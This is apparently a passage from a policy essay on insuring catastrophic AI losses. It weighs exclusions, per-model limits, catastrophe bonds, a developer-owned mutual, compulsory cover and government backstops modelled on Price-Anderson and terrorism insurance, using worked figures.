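Anthropic questions both insurers' expertise and their capacity in its stock-market prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also warns that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). More capital would help with capacity, but an insurer that cannot judge a safety claim also needs better evidence.

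Sellers reports that the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a maximum. Depending on which losses these promises cover, Anthropic could face many customers' claims at once.

Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so Anthropic's warning does not measure how much insurers can pay. Trout and colleagues are more optimistic, and think private insurers could, with strain, cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They also think insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate. If so, the industry could pay for the $2.5 billion year. At present, insurers mostly avoid the problem by excluding some shared failures and keeping limits in the tens of millions.

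An AI disaster could also reduce an insurer's capital just when it has claims to pay. Trout and colleagues report that leading AI companies account for roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared. If the insurer had invested all $2.45 billion of its capital in shares and they fell by 20 per cent, it would be $490 million short. Insurers also hold many bonds, so the real shortfall would probably be smaller.

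A remedy that adds capacity could still leave the public worse off if it made developers test less. Developers already have reasons to avoid testing. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, according to EconoTimes, that delaying or restricting a model for more tests could harm its competitive position.

### Exclusions and limits on each model

The simplest remedy is to exclude losses that come from the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend this for accumulation risks that insurers cannot yet handle. The insurer would then have to show that the model, rather than the customer's own software, caused the loss. Investigators could run the attacker's requests on the model alone and check the customer's logs. If the model still carried out the attack, that would be strong evidence that the exclusion applied.

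An exclusion protects the insurer but does little to encourage testing. The software company would bear the loss, even though it cannot check the developer's claim. Under standard terms such as OpenAI's, it could recover little from the developer. Large customers might demand an audit, but small ones have little bargaining power. The insurer would also have less reason to check the developer's claim, because it would no longer have to pay if the claim were false.

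An insurer can instead limit how many policies it sells on each model. Suppose it spreads the 100 policies evenly across four models, each with its own 2 per cent chance of having the capability it is claimed to lack. The expected loss is still $50 million, but the 1-in-100-year loss falls from $2.5 billion to about $900 million, and the premium before expenses falls from $2.95 million to $1.35 million.

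This works only if the four claims are unlikely to be false together. Testers who use the same tools may miss the same capability in every model, and a new hacking technique could make several claims false in the same month. Three developers serve most of the market, so the insurer may also struggle to find enough customers elsewhere. Still, a limit on each model keeps the insurer's own money at risk, so it has a reason to check the evidence. It could allow more policies on models that have passed better tests, which would give developers a reason to pay for those tests.

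### Catastrophe bonds

An insurer can pass part of a very large loss to investors through a catastrophe bond. Investors put money into a trust and receive above-market interest. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer uses some or all of the money to pay claims, and the investors lose that amount.

Suppose the insurer of the 100 companies sells a $1 billion bond that pays for losses between $1 billion and $2 billion. If the claim that the model lacks the capability is false, the losses will probably use up the whole bond, so investors can expect to lose about $20 million a year. Without the bond, the insurer would bear that $20 million itself and spend about $100 million a year on extra capital. The bond would therefore save the insurer money if investors accepted a return of less than about 12 per cent a year above the interest on safe investments.

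Investors might ask for more than that, because they know much less about the model than its developer does. Trout and colleagues say that such bonds are expensive because the trust must hold the full amount from the start, and that the bonds make up only about 0.5 per cent of the cyber insurance market. Some researchers hope the bonds' prices would show what investors collectively believe about rare AI disasters. But if investors all relied on the same weak test, the price would reflect that test's mistakes.

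Whether the bonds encourage testing depends on who pays the interest. If the developer pays it, and investors accept a lower rate after a thorough audit, the developer has a reason to arrange one. If the insurer pays it and spreads the cost evenly across its customers, the developer no longer has that reason. Trout and colleagues conclude that bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits.

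### A mutual owned by developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders, as Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is by American nuclear operators. Trout and colleagues consider it critical to the nuclear industry's success in regulating itself. They suggest that leading AI companies could form a similar body to insure one another against catastrophes and pay for safety research that no company wants to fund alone. Trout goes further and recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, for the few largest developers.

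Suppose five developers in a mutual share every loss equally, and one of them would be liable for $2.5 billion if its capability-absence claim were false. If the chance of that liability is 2 per cent a year, its expected loss is $50 million a year. It bears $10 million of this, and the other four members bear $40 million. Unless its contributions rise when its evidence is poor, joining the mutual removes four-fifths of its financial reason to test.

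But the other members now have a reason to check its work. A $1 million audit that halved the chance of a false claim would save them a combined $20 million a year. They also understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer does, and an accident at one developer could damage all their reputations. A single mutual also avoids a problem that Abraham and Schwarcz raised, since it would not lose a customer to a rival after paying to make that customer safer.

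The members are competitors, so they may not want to show one another their test records, but the mutual could employ its own engineers to read them in confidence. A harder problem is that five similar companies do not spread risk very well. If each has a separate 2 per cent chance of a false claim, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one claim is false. Each member would therefore exchange a small chance of losing $2.5 billion for a larger chance of losing $500 million. If they all used the same testing methods, several claims could prove false together and use up the mutual's money. For these reasons, Trout and colleagues expect a mutual to need ordinary insurers and reinsurers as partners, though they do not expect those partners to supply most of the capacity.

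### Compulsory insurance

Trout doubts that developers would form such an insurer without government intervention, and proposes a law requiring them to buy cover. One reason to require it is that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up worth $200 million has a 2 per cent chance of being liable for $2.5 billion. The expected harm is $50 million, but the owners' expected loss is only $4 million. An audit that costs $3 million and halves the chance would reduce the expected harm by $25 million but the owners' expected loss by only $2 million, so they would not buy it.

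If the law required the start-up to insure the full $2.5 billion, and the insurer based its price on the evidence, the audit would reduce the premium by at least $25 million, which would give the start-up a strong reason to pay for the audit. A requirement to insure only $10 million would have little effect, because the start-up could already afford a loss of that size.

Trout therefore prefers to require insurance only for catastrophic risks, not for routine losses as well. Trout would also prohibit pure captives, insurers that a company owns and uses to insure only itself. A captive can set money aside, but nobody outside the company loses anything if the company's tests are poor, so no outsider has a financial reason to check them.

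If the law required $2.5 billion of cover before any insurer was willing to sell it, the requirement would in effect ban the model. A government might accept that for a very dangerous model, but it would make little sense for one whose developer had good evidence that it was harmless. Lawmakers could raise the required amount in stages as insurers gained experience. They would also have to stop developers from choosing whichever insurer asked the fewest questions, and requiring all developers to insure through a single mutual might do that better than an open market.

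### What governments did for nuclear power and terrorism

Some losses are too large for any private arrangement to cover, and governments usually end up paying part of them. A developer that expects a government rescue has less reason to prevent a disaster. Trout and colleagues argue that a government can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on the share it will pay and asking for something in return.

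The Price-Anderson Act divides payment for an American nuclear accident into three layers. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Trout and colleagues credit the arrangement with giving private insurers the confidence to enter the market, and report that it has brought the government a modest net income.

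Under the same layers, insurers would pay $500 million of the $2.5 billion loss from the 100 policies, and the AI industry would pay the other $2 billion. The government would pay nothing until losses passed $13.5 billion. But the middle layer would be harder for AI companies to support, because $13 billion split among nearly 100 American reactors is about $130 million each, while three large AI developers would each have to pay more than $4 billion.

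American terrorism insurance worked differently. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers abruptly withdrew cover for terrorism, which halted large construction projects and grounded commercial aircraft until the government stepped in. Through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the government then promised federal money for very large losses, and private insurers returned. Trout and colleagues describe the programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made insured parties less careful.

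AI insurers might withdraw in the same way if one claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability proved false, because they could no longer trust similar claims about other models. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years if it led insurers and investors to pull out. That is a worst case, but it is why a government might want an agreement in place before the first large loss.

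A free public guarantee would also distort the prices of the two safety claims. Suppose the government promised to pay all losses above $500 million across the 100 policies. For the capability-absence claim, the insurer's expected loss would fall from $50 million to $10 million, and its 1-in-100-year loss from $2.5 billion to $500 million. The premium before expenses would drop from $2.95 million to $0.59 million. The premium for independent safeguards would stay at $0.75 million, because their losses rarely exceed $500 million. Customers would then pay less to rely on the claim that can fail everywhere at once than on independent safeguards, and taxpayers would bear an average of $40 million a year in losses.

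If the government charged $40 million for the guarantee, the premium would rise to $0.99 million. Developers would still gain from testing if the government also reduced the charge when they had good evidence. A test that lowered the chance of a false claim from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would halve the government's expected cost, so the charge could fall by $20 million. The government could make the guarantee conditional on an audit by a licensed verification organisation of the kind CSIS has proposed.

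The law could also determine who pays. Trout and colleagues discuss exclusive liability, under which victims can sue only one designated party for a given kind of harm. If that party were the developer, insurers could write one large policy instead of 100 smaller ones and would know exactly how much depended on the model. The developer, which is best able to test the model, would bear the cost of a false claim. But the 100 software companies would have less reason to maintain their own safeguards, so this arrangement suits claims that a model lacks a capability better than it suits safeguards that each company runs for itself.

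Governments can contribute evidence as well as money. Trout and colleagues suggest that national-security agencies could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of leading models. Such a score might be more useful than a private audit for a claim that a model cannot help make a novel biological weapon, because the agencies can test the model against secret knowledge that commercial testers aren't allowed to see.
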